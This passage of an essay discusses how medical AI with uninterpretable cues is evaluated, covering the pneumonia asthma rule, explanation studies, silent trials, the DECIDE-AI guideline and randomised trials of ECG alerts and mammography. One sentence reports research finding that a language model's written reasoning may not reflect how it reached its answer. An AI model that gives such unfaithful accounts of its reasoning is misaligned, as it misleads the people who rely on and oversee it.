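Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world if people bring in other evidence, such as established theory or experiments on the thing itself. They also accept that a model can justify a prediction without such evidence. Their argument therefore doesn't count against using the liver network to decide whom to test. It would count against developing a drug that acts on the fat around bowel tumours merely because a reliable model uses tumour cells beside fat to predict who will die.

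### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, partly to identify patients doctors could safely treat at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data produced rules that people could read. One of those rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

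The pattern was real, but it existed only because hospitals gave these patients intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the network because they worried that it had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed. Rich Caruana and colleagues made the case famous in 2015, when they presented a readable model whose users could find the asthma term and correct it by hand.

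London replies that a model that ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk is accurate about who will die under standard care. The error is to use it to predict who would be safe without that care. Every patient's outcome in the data reflects the treatment they received, so correcting the asthma term doesn't make the rest of the model suitable for that purpose. London also warns that readable models can encourage this error, because people may mistake a plausible association for a cause.

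London is right about the error, but people discovered it by reading the rule. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the error, since the predictions were correct for them. Someone who asked how treatment had affected the data might have seen the general danger without looking inside any model, but wouldn't have known that asthma was the problem.

The rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Being able to read a rule would help less if it concerned an unfamiliar feature of a heart trace, because doctors would have no expectation to compare it with.

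### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues oppose laws that would require explanations of black-box medical systems. Such explanations are usually produced afterwards by imitating the system, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the output. Babic and colleagues call these explanations "fool's gold" because people feel they understand the system better when they don't. Two almost identical images can also receive quite different explanations, and users tend to make a story out of whatever explanation they are given.

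They would rather regulators demand good clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting doctors vary the inputs and see how the output changes. They make an exception for researchers who use explanations to generate testable hypotheses, as Delavari and colleagues did.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. In one study they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone, because they were better at telling when to follow the model. In another, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. They also cite studies with less favourable results, in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance or made the team of human and AI less accurate, and people trusted empty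 explanations about as much as genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that explanations are one useful tool among several. Babic and colleagues could accept much of this, since their main objection is to making explanations compulsory.

Written reasons carry a similar risk. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that people should be discouraged from asking models to justify themselves to users.

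The lung study's findings may not apply to superhuman cues, because a radiologist can judge a highlighted lesion by eye. Ophthalmologists can do the same with diabetic eye damage. Djoumessi and colleagues had six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, grade sets of 60 photographs unaided, with their network's prediction, and with the prediction plus the image patches that contributed most to it. They report that the system improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and cut screening time by about a quarter. If the task had been to tell men's retinas from women's, the highlighted patches would have been of little use to ophthalmologists who hadn't yet learned what to look for.

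This network does weaken another of Babic and colleagues' arguments, that insisting on interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. At least for diseases with small, local signs, developers can build deep learning models that are interpretable.

### Comparing what the doctor and the model saw

Doctors may want something simpler than an account of how the model works. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software around a model that predicts cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. Three clinicians tried the software on nine infants, seeing each prediction only after deciding on the child's care.

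The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations such as heat maps. When they asked what would help, the clinicians couldn't say. Then the model gave the second infant a 1% risk, although the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had seen in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

The team responded with a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. For the next infant, the risk rose near the end, so the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it occurs alone. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them watched the video again and carried out another movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no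 clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph gave the clinicians a reason to look again. With nine infants and no long-term outcomes, the study can't show that looking again improved their decisions. The graph also doesn't identify what in the video raised the predicted risk. The clinicians guessed that it was the clenched fist, but they might have noticed the fist even if the model had been responding to something they couldn't see.

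### Joy Milne and the smell of Parkinson's disease

People can also notice cues that nobody can explain. Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse, noticed a change in her husband's smell years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. She later noticed the same smell on other people with the disease and told a researcher at the University of Edinburgh.

Researchers tested her before anyone knew what she was smelling. They gave her T-shirts worn by six people with Parkinson's and six without, and didn't tell her which were which. She classified 11 of the 12 correctly. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that well about once in 300 attempts. Her one apparent mistake was to say that someone in the comparison group had Parkinson's, and doctors diagnosed that person with the disease some months later.

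The smell was strongest on the upper back, not under the arms, which suggested that it came from sebum, the skin's oily secretion, rather than sweat. In 2019, chemists at the University of Manchester and their colleagues reported that people with the disease had different levels of several compounds in their sebum.

The T-shirt test was enough to justify taking Milne's ability seriously. The chemistry gave researchers something they could measure without her. It also gave them a reason to check whether skin conditions or medicines that alter sebum would distort the results of a sebum-based test.

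### Predicting where a cue will fail

An explanation of an AI system can be useful in the same way. If a model relies on eyeliner to detect low haemoglobin, it will probably miss more cases among women who don't wear any, and it could perform worse at a clinic that asks patients to remove their make-up. Few people would think to compare results for women with and without eyeliner unless they knew the model relied on it.

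*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. The researchers inferred from this that the network relied on the fovea. If they had known that beforehand, they could have predicted the failure. Reliance on the fovea may also help explain why Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUROC of only 0.80 with images from a varied group of eye patients, although the studies differed in other ways too.

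For this purpose, an explanation has to match what the model does, but it doesn't have to explain the disease. A hospital that knows the model uses eyeliner to predict haemoglobin can work out which patients to test first, even though eyeliner has no effect on haemoglobin. A partial explanation will predict only some of the failures. The five retinal features that Delavari and colleagues verified fall well short of explaining an AUROC of 0.97, so a hospital that tested only the groups those features suggest could miss failures caused by the rest of the cue.

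## Silent trials and first use on patients

A hospital can also look for failures that nobody anticipated by running a *silent trial*, also known as shadow mode. It runs the system on its own new patients, hides the outputs from the people treating them, and later checks how many were right.

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers trained a network on ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the stored images, held out of training, its AUROC was 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes running the network on new patients between August and December 2020. Doctors treated the children as usual, while a separate team recorded the network's predictions and later looked up who had been operated on. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen cut-off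 the network flagged all 523 kidneys.

The researchers suspected several causes. The new patients were younger, the blocked kidneys were distributed differently between left and right, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the network, its AUROC rose to about 0.85.

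They had tried several remedies on the same patients, so luck could have contributed to that figure. They therefore retrained the network on the old and new patients together and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92. Testing on more images from the original archive would probably not have exposed the fault, nor would knowing which part of the kidney the network relied on.

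Silent trials can also expose mistakes in how researchers chose their patients. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside medical records, gives the example of excluding patients for reasons known only after the prediction. Researchers might, for instance, train a model only on people who later had a biopsy, but nobody can tell who those people are when the model makes its prediction.

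### Recording outputs and checking them later

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, ran a silent trial with an unusually good reference test. Their network, EAGLE, predicts from ordinary stained slides of lung tumours whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of the first drug. Doctors normally check for the mutation with molecular tests. A rapid test takes about two days, but it uses up tissue and misses some mutations. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks.

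The researchers wanted to know whether EAGLE could spare some patients the rapid test. A very low score would count as negative and a very high one as positive, and only the samples in between would go for rapid testing. They used earlier samples to choose three pairs of cut-offs, which they fixed before the trial. From May to August 2024, EAGLE typically produced a score within 44 minutes of a sample's arrival in the molecular laboratory, and the sequencing result took about 18 days.

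On 197 samples, EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.890. With the most cautious cut-offs, the hospital could have skipped 18% of rapid tests, fewer than the 25% expected from the earlier samples. With the least cautious cut-offs, it could have skipped 43%, as expected. In both cases, more than 96% of the negative results would have been correct, compared with about 95% for the rapid test alone in previous years.

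No doctor saw EAGLE's scores, so patients had their usual tests and the researchers could check its negatives as well as its positives. Checking negatives is harder for the liver network, because most people it doesn't flag never have a liver test. For EAGLE, the researchers could check only samples with enough tissue for sequencing. The trial therefore provides little evidence about patients with too little tissue, who could benefit most from skipping the rapid test.

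Some tumours that EAGLE wrongly marked as positive had mutations in related genes, so it may be detecting an appearance that several mutations share.

In such a trial, someone has to store each output before the truth is known and match it to the right patient weeks later. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software that does this. Three institutions have used it to test EAGLE. The software saves each score with the slide's identity and the model's version, logs failed runs, and attaches later test results to the original record. The log of failures matters because a system can look accurate if researchers count only the slides it processed.

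A silent trial can also show whether a cut-off is set correctly. In Toronto, the clinicians wanted the network to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, because missing one could do serious harm. In the second trial it caught at least 97% but raised false alarms for nearly half of the healthy ones. The researchers could have raised the cut-off to get closer to the intended balance, but they would then have needed to test the new cut-off on new patients.

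The reference standard in Toronto was weaker than EAGLE's. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. Because the trial was silent, the network's predictions at least didn't influence that decision.

Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports that EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.83 in 1,759 patients at another cancer centre. Many of those samples came from tumours that had spread, on which EAGLE performs less well, so the drop is smaller than it seems. Another model, DeepGEM, had an AUROC of 0.88 on a public collection of slides but only 0.68 at the same centre.

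### What silent trials have left unmeasured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 of the 891 articles it found from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value. Far fewer described checking the outputs against what was actually wrong with patients at the site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. Calculating an AUROC requires some record of who was ill, but that record may be only an unverified diagnosis code.

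The studies also paid less attention to how people would use the system and what those affected thought of it. Kwong and colleagues did ask families, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (February 2026) announced the review and noted that silent trials still had no formal guidelines. The international group CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) plans to write some. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" because so many models fail at that stage.

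CANAIRI wants to broaden these trials to cover more, including staff workflow, law, cost and public acceptance. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also suggest using them to check fairness locally and choose cut-offs. Because Alex John London co-wrote that paper, his defence of track records requires evidence from the hospital that will use the system as well as from its developer.

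A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the outputs, however broad it becomes. Some researchers gather part of this evidence by showing clinicians the output after they have decided. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a study in Singapore in which five nurses and five junior doctors settled on a plan for each patient before surgery, then asked a chatbot their questions and noted whether its advice matched. This measures how often the clinicians and the chatbot agree, but not whether the clinicians would have changed the plan if they had seen the advice earlier.

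### When the hidden output is a warning

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* describes a network that identifies people at high risk of sudden cardiac death whom doctors overlook. These people might benefit from an implanted defibrillator. If a hospital ran the network silently, the researchers would have a list of patients who might die suddenly, but those patients' doctors wouldn't see it.

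Some silent trials rule out acting on individual flags. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers anonymised the data, reviewed the outputs afterwards and did not change anyone's care.

The Toronto trial shows why withholding a network's flags during a silent trial can be defensible. The first version of the network flagged every kidney, so passing on its flags would have alarmed every family needlessly. The children received the same care they would have had without the trial.

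This defence weakens as evidence for the cue builds up. In the earlier blood-test example, testing flagged people was worthwhile once the clinic was more than 25% confident in the cue. If researchers already have that much confidence, hiding the flags makes patients worse off on average, and the silent period should last only long enough to find faults like the wrong file format. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes a related point about withholding risk scores from some patients so that a model can be updated. Once the scores have proved helpful, doctors are no longer in *equipoise*, the uncertainty about which option is better that usually justifies a randomised trial.

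Researchers who can identify the patients should therefore agree on a rule before they start. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) discusses whether researchers have a duty to watch for harm and intervene. Leaving this to each researcher's judgement is likely to produce inconsistent decisions, as *A Just Standard* argues about abnormalities found by chance in research brain scans. It adds that junior researchers may feel too inexperienced to decide, and that a data scientist probably couldn't recognise an abnormality.

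*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a procedure that silent trials could adapt. Software looked for abnormalities that radiologists had left out of their reports. A radiologist employed by the software company discarded the false alarms and trivial findings, and radiologists at the two hospitals involved reviewed the rest. If the software relied on a hidden cue in a heart trace, the reviewer would have no finding to look at, so they would have to search the patient's records for other evidence or ask for a new test.

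A sensible rule would depend on what the follow-up involves. If the condition is dangerous but treatable and there is a quick, safe test for it, someone outside the treating team could check that the system isn't flagging everyone, then alert the doctor to the highest scores. An unproven flag might justify seeing a cardiologist, but not implanting a defibrillator. The researchers should report these patients separately, because the trial is no longer silent for them.

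A rule for alerting doctors also affects what researchers should tell patients. Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least know when their data are part of an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. A trial with such a rule might affect those decisions, unlike a completely silent one. The expert panel in Nichol (2026), which considered trials of autonomous AI, also asked whether patients can get the care that an AI's recommendation calls for. This matters for alerts too, because a warning is of little use to a patient who can't get an appointment with a cardiologist.

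### DECIDE-AI

*Early live evaluation* follows a silent trial and is the first small-scale use in which the AI's outputs affect real decisions. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out what researchers should report about this stage. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers systems that support human decisions rather than replace them.

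They developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals, see the group's ratings and then rate again. The organisers started with 54 possible items. In the first round, 123 experts scored each one from 1 to 9 for importance and suggested others. The organisers then dropped only two items, both about health economics, which many experts considered a separate matter. In the second round, 138 experts rated the revised list. Altogether, 151 people from 18 countries took part, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives, although the UK was overrepresented.

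A group of 16 then met online in June 2021 and voted on every item, keeping those that at least 80% supported. Another 16 experts commented on whether the draft was clear and usable. The final list has 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 subitems, and ten generic items, such as funding and statistical methods.

Vasey and colleagues place early live evaluation between offline testing, which includes silent trials, and large comparative trials. They compare it to the first two phases of drug testing, which mainly examine a drug's safety and its performance in small groups. A control group is optional at this stage because the studies are usually too small to show whether patients benefit. Researchers can instead find out whether the system works in a busy clinic, how people use it and what goes wrong.

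### Items that matter most for a hidden cue

DECIDE-AI applies to any AI system that supports clinical decisions, but some of its items are especially important when users can't check the cue.

**Intended use.** Researchers should state the condition, the patients, the users and when in a patient's care the system is used. They should also explain who made the final decision and how. For the liver network, "detects cirrhosis" would be too vague, but readers would know what evidence to look for if the stated use were "prompts a family doctor to consider a blood test in adults with no known cirrhosis".

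**Training.** Researchers should describe how they trained users on the system. Users of software that marks spots on a mammogram can learn from examples of good and bad marks. They can't do that with a cue that people can't see, so the training has to cover how often flags are right, which patients the system hasn't been tested on, and what to do after a flag. DECIDE-AI also includes learning curves, which show how users' performance changes with experience. Users may learn little from experience with a hidden cue unless someone tells them which flags were right.

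**Agreement and disagreement.** The report should include how often users followed the output, why they departed from it, and whether it changed their minds. When a radiologist overrules a mark on an X-ray because it is only a rib, the researchers learn about an error. When a doctor ignores a flag from the liver network, the researchers learn mostly about the doctor's other evidence or attitude to AI. High agreement doesn't show that a system is accurate either, since doctors could follow most of its flags even if most were wrong.

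**Errors and harms.** Researchers should explain how they defined and looked for serious errors, then report how common the errors were, what seemed to cause them and whether anyone could correct them. They should also report harm to patients, including indirect harm. If users can't recognise a wrong flag, a report based on their complaints will mostly list crashes and delays. To count wrong outputs, researchers must arrange follow-up tests, including tests of some patients the system didn't flag.

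Researchers should identify the version they used and report when and why they changed the system, and what happened to the results afterwards. These details matter when the cue is hidden, because a retrained network may rely on a different cue even if its accuracy stays the same. The experts disagreed about whether researchers should change a system during a study. Vasey and colleagues accept changes at this early stage if they are safe and openly reported, since developers can then settle on a final version before a large trial.

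### Why interpretability was left out

DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability, although the experts discussed it at length. Some argued that an output's clinical value may not depend on whether anyone can interpret it. Interpretability also had no generally accepted measure. The group left out users' trust for a similar reason, even though trust affects how much a system influences decisions.

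These omissions don't mean the experts sided with London against those who want interpretable models. Vasey and colleagues note that a consensus process favours ideas on which nearly everyone already agrees, and they call for more research on both subjects. Researchers can still report an explanation if they have one. They have to describe the inputs and how the system presented its outputs, so a reader would know, for example, that doctors saw a heat map, but not whether it was faithful to the model.

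### Reporting standards and how well studies meet them

DECIDE-AI belongs to a family of guidelines, each for a different kind of study. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI cover earlier-stage work on prediction and diagnosis. SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for large trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results.

| Stage | Guideline | What the report is about |
|---|---|---|
| Building and validating a model | TRIPOD+AI | How researchers developed and tested a model for diagnosis or prognosis |
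| Measuring diagnostic accuracy before live use | STARD-AI | How often the system's diagnoses are correct |
| Silent trial | CANAIRI guidance planned | Performance and practical fit at the intended site |
| First small-scale live use | DECIDE-AI | Safety, usefulness and how people use the system |
| Planning a large comparative trial | SPIRIT-AI | The trial protocol |
| Reporting a large comparative trial | CONSORT-AI | Effects on patients, including harms |

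More such frameworks have appeared since DECIDE-AI. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI by February 2026. Only 11.4% both required validation on independent data and considered whether the study's design was sound.

A report can follow DECIDE-AI fully and still describe a poor study. Researchers who didn't examine learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and explaining why. Vasey and colleagues warn readers not to treat adherence as a sign of good methods, and the guideline doesn't replace regulators' requirements. A hospital therefore can't treat a completed checklist as permission to use a system more widely.

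Studies often omit even basic details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of 36 commercial systems for analysing eye images, including 50 studies by researchers independent of the manufacturer. Only 35 of the 131 reported which version of the model they had tested, and only 29 reported calculating how many cases they needed. Some of the studies may predate the guidelines, so these figures don't directly measure how well people follow them. But without the version, a hospital can't tell whether a published result applies to the product it is buying.

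Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that the original CONSORT guideline improved reports of ordinary trials, and say that DECIDE-AI's effect has not yet been assessed. Reporting guidelines can help only when studies are done. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials.

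### A sample report on an unexplained cue

Suppose two clinics try out a network that predicts sudden cardiac death from an ordinary ECG. A report that followed DECIDE-AI might include the entries below. All the figures are invented.

| Item | What the report might say |
|---|---|
| Intended use | A flag prompts a doctor to consider referring an adult to a cardiologist. Nobody implants a defibrillator because of a flag alone. |
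| Users and training | Twelve doctors had a one-hour session on the network's accuracy and on the patients it had not been tested on. |
| Use | Over three months, the network analysed ECGs from 1,000 patients and flagged 40. |
| Agreement | Doctors referred 30 of the 40 and gave reasons for not referring the other ten. |
| Errors | The software failed on another 25 ECGs, and six flags reached doctors more than a week late. |
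| Harms | No referred patient had a serious complication from the follow-up tests. Two reported severe anxiety. |
| Changes | The network stayed the same. In week six the researchers reworded the alert, and referrals rose from 10 of the first 18 flags to 20 of the next 22. |
| Findings after referral | Cardiologists found a treatable heart problem in five of the 30 patients. |

The results suggest that the clinics were able to run the system and that it would send a cardiologist about 30 new patients for every 1,000 ECGs. They also show that the software needed repairs. The rise in referrals suggests that the new wording made doctors more willing to act, although they may also have become used to the system. It isn't evidence that the flags became more accurate, because the network hadn't changed.

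The lack of serious complications among the 30 patients is only slightly reassuring. Even if the follow-up tests caused a serious complication in one in ten patients, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in a group that size. If the rate were one in 20, the chance would be about 21%.

Three months would also be too short to judge the prediction. Suppose flagged patients have a 5% risk of sudden death per year if the cue is valid and a 0.5% risk if it is worthless. Among 40 flagged patients, the chance of no deaths in three months would be about 61% if the cue is valid and 95% if it is worthless. Three months without deaths would therefore be only slight evidence against the cue, and even that would be hard to interpret if some of the patients had been treated.

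The five heart problems look more encouraging, but the clinics didn't refer any unflagged patients for comparison. Cardiologists might have found as many problems in 30 unflagged patients of the same age.

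## Randomised trials and what they leave unknown

A randomised trial supplies the comparison those two clinics lacked. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors receive the system's outputs, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If one group then does better by more than chance would easily explain, the outputs probably caused the difference.

### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

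Researchers can randomise individual patients, so that a doctor receives alerts about some of them but not others. This balances the groups well even with few doctors, because each doctor treats patients in both. But the alerts may also change how the doctor treats the other patients, which would make the alerts seem less useful than they are.

Randomising doctors, whole clinics or care teams, as in DULCE, reduces that problem but gives chance more influence on the result. If 20 clinics take part, one outstanding clinic can skew the result, however many patients it has. Doctors also know which group they are in before they see a patient, which may affect whom they test. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about a trial that counted only patients who had an ECG, because the doctors who ordered the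 ECGs already knew whether they would get alerts.

Whatever researchers randomise, they test the cue together with doctors' response to it. An excellent network won't help patients if doctors ignore it, and a mediocre one might help by making doctors take a second look. So a trial's result, good or bad, doesn't prove whether the cue itself is useful.

### An alert that reduced deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a network that estimates from an ECG how likely a patient is to die soon. The trial involved 39 emergency and internal medicine doctors in Taiwan and 15,965 of their patients, who had ECGs for anything from chest pain to a routine check before surgery. The researchers randomised the patients, and for about half of them the doctor received the network's report, plus a text message within minutes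 if the risk was high. High risk meant a score above what 95% of the general population would get. About a tenth of the hospital patients scored that high, since they were sicker than average.

Doctors had no standard response to such an alert. Chin Lin, who led the research, said the team asked them to take the alerts seriously and decide on the best care themselves (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*).

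Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of those receiving usual care. The *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast deaths occur in two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), meaning the death rate was 17% lower with alerts. Among patients with high-risk traces, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* puts the difference at about seven deaths per 100 such patients. About one patient in ten had a high-risk trace, so this accounts for nearly all of the difference between the full groups. We would expect that pattern if the alerts caused the reduction, because doctors got no text messages about the other patients.

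Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain how the alerts saved lives. The most striking difference was in deaths from heart disease, which killed 0.2% of flagged patients with alerts and 2.4% without. With roughly 800 flagged patients in each group, that would be about two deaths compared with 19, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 99%. Heart disease also accounts for less than a third of the seven deaths per 100 that the alerts seem to have prevented, so most of the people saved would apparently have died of something else.

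That makes more sense given what the network detects. In the usual-care group, high scores were also associated with deaths from cancer and sepsis. Lin and colleagues found that the scores correlated most closely with age, heart rate and an early-warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs such as blood pressure. Part of what the network detects is therefore routine information, and as with DULCE, alerts based on such information might have done as much good.

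Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who wasn't involved in the trial, told Merschel that the benefit might have come from doctors spending more time with some patients and testing them more, not from the predictions themselves. The trial can't settle this, because it had no group whose doctors received the same number of alerts but based on the early-warning score instead of the predictions.

### How far to trust the mortality result

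An interval from 0.70 to 0.99 is compatible with anything from a 30% lower death rate to almost no effect. Roughly 290 patients died in the alert group and 340 in the comparison group, and fewer than ten additional deaths in the alert group would have been enough for the interval to include no effect. A hospital that adopts the system therefore shouldn't count on the estimated 17% reduction.

The result for high-risk traces is firmer because the researchers planned that analysis in advance, its interval excludes 1 by a wide margin, and the alerts had a significantly larger effect in patients with these traces than in the rest. But it comes from the same patients as the overall result, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

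Because the researchers randomised patients rather than doctors, having only 39 doctors is less of a weakness when judging whether the alerts worked in those hospitals. If they had randomised doctors, a few unusually good ones could have produced the difference. The small number does make it harder to tell whether the alerts would work elsewhere. The 39 had agreed to take part, and the researchers had asked them to take the alerts seriously. Doctors who are tired of false alarms, or who have no intensive care beds to spare, might respond differently.

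The two groups shared wards, which could also have inflated the result. If an alert moved one patient into the last intensive care bed, a patient in the usual-care group may have gone without. If that patient then died, the alerts would have looked better than they were. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this, but the trial would need many hospitals to be convincing.

Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at low risk of bias. Thirteen of its authors may benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military network use the system. Fourteen military hospitals were already using it by November 2023, before the full results came out. Taj and colleagues searched up to May 2026 for randomised trials of AI decision support in internal medicine, and this was the only one they found with deaths as its main outcome. A repeat of the trial by researchers with no stake in the product would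 be more useful than further analysis of the same patients.

### Finding weak hearts in clinics and on wards

Most trials of ECG networks count diagnoses instead of deaths. The best known is EAGLE (unrelated to the lung-tumour network of the same name), the earlier trial in which alerts raised diagnoses of a weak heart pump without greatly increasing ultrasounds. Doctors call the condition a low *ejection fraction*, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. People can have it for years without symptoms.

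According to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, the researchers randomised 120 care teams at 45 sites in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The AI alert recommended an ultrasound, but the clinician decided whether to order one.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar tool on hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists, randomising the patients by medical record number. The EAGLE figures in the table come from Taj and colleagues and from Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*.

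| | EAGLE, primary care | Tsai and colleagues, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,641 | 13,631 |
| Share flagged | 6% | 9% |
| Flagged patients who had an ultrasound, alerts vs usual care | 49.6% vs 38.1% | 36.7% vs 42.5% |
| New diagnoses among flagged patients | 19.5% vs 14.5% | 13.0% vs 8.9% |
| New diagnoses among all patients | 2.1% vs 1.6% | 1.5% vs 1.1% |

In EAGLE, the alerts worked by getting more flagged patients scanned. Half of the flagged patients still had no ultrasound, and 38% would probably have had one without the alert, so the alert changed the decision for only about one flagged patient in nine. The same alerts might have had a larger effect if clinicians had followed them more often.

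In the Taiwanese hospital, flagged patients in the alert group had slightly fewer ultrasounds but more diagnoses. Of those scanned, 34.2% had a weak heart, compared with 20.2% under usual care. Tsai and colleagues think the alerts prompted doctors to consult cardiologists, who helped them choose whom to scan. Consultations rose from 23.5% to 29.3% of flagged patients, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the results and treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

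The hospital trial is also weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers had registered a different main outcome, an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days, and planned to include 84,000 patients. They reported an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 30 days, in about a sixth as many patients, and updated the registry only in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended. They say they changed the plan early for clinical reasons. But trial plans are registered publicly so that readers don't have to rely on such assurances, since researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the data can pick one that looks good by chance. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias for this reason.

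Deaths within 30 days were almost the same in both groups (4.3% with alerts, 4.5% without). This doesn't contradict the mortality trial, which used a different network to look for something else. A month is also probably too short for heart-failure treatment to affect survival much.

### MASAI and non-inferiority

In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists could look at whatever the AI marked. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,934 women. Half had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, the AI marked suspicious spots and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

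The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next appointment or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

The researchers designed MASAI as a *non-inferiority* trial, not to prove that AI was better. In this kind of trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, usually because it has some other advantage, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. In MASAI the advantage was less work for radiologists, and the margin was 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI passed.

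This doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. The 20% margin is a judgement rather than a statistical result. Someone had to decide that the saving in work justified accepting up to about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women.

AI-supported screening found more of the cancers, with a sensitivity of 80.5% compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists probably helped keep it that high, since they could see when a marked spot was harmless, whereas doctors can't check a flagged heart trace by eye. So although MASAI is much larger than the Taiwanese mortality trial, it provides little support for acting on cues that nobody can see.

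### Better decisions, similar outcomes

The same applies to much of the evidence from trials. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. In 37 of them, software analysed video for gastroenterologists, such as by pointing out growths in the bowel that the doctor could then see and remove.

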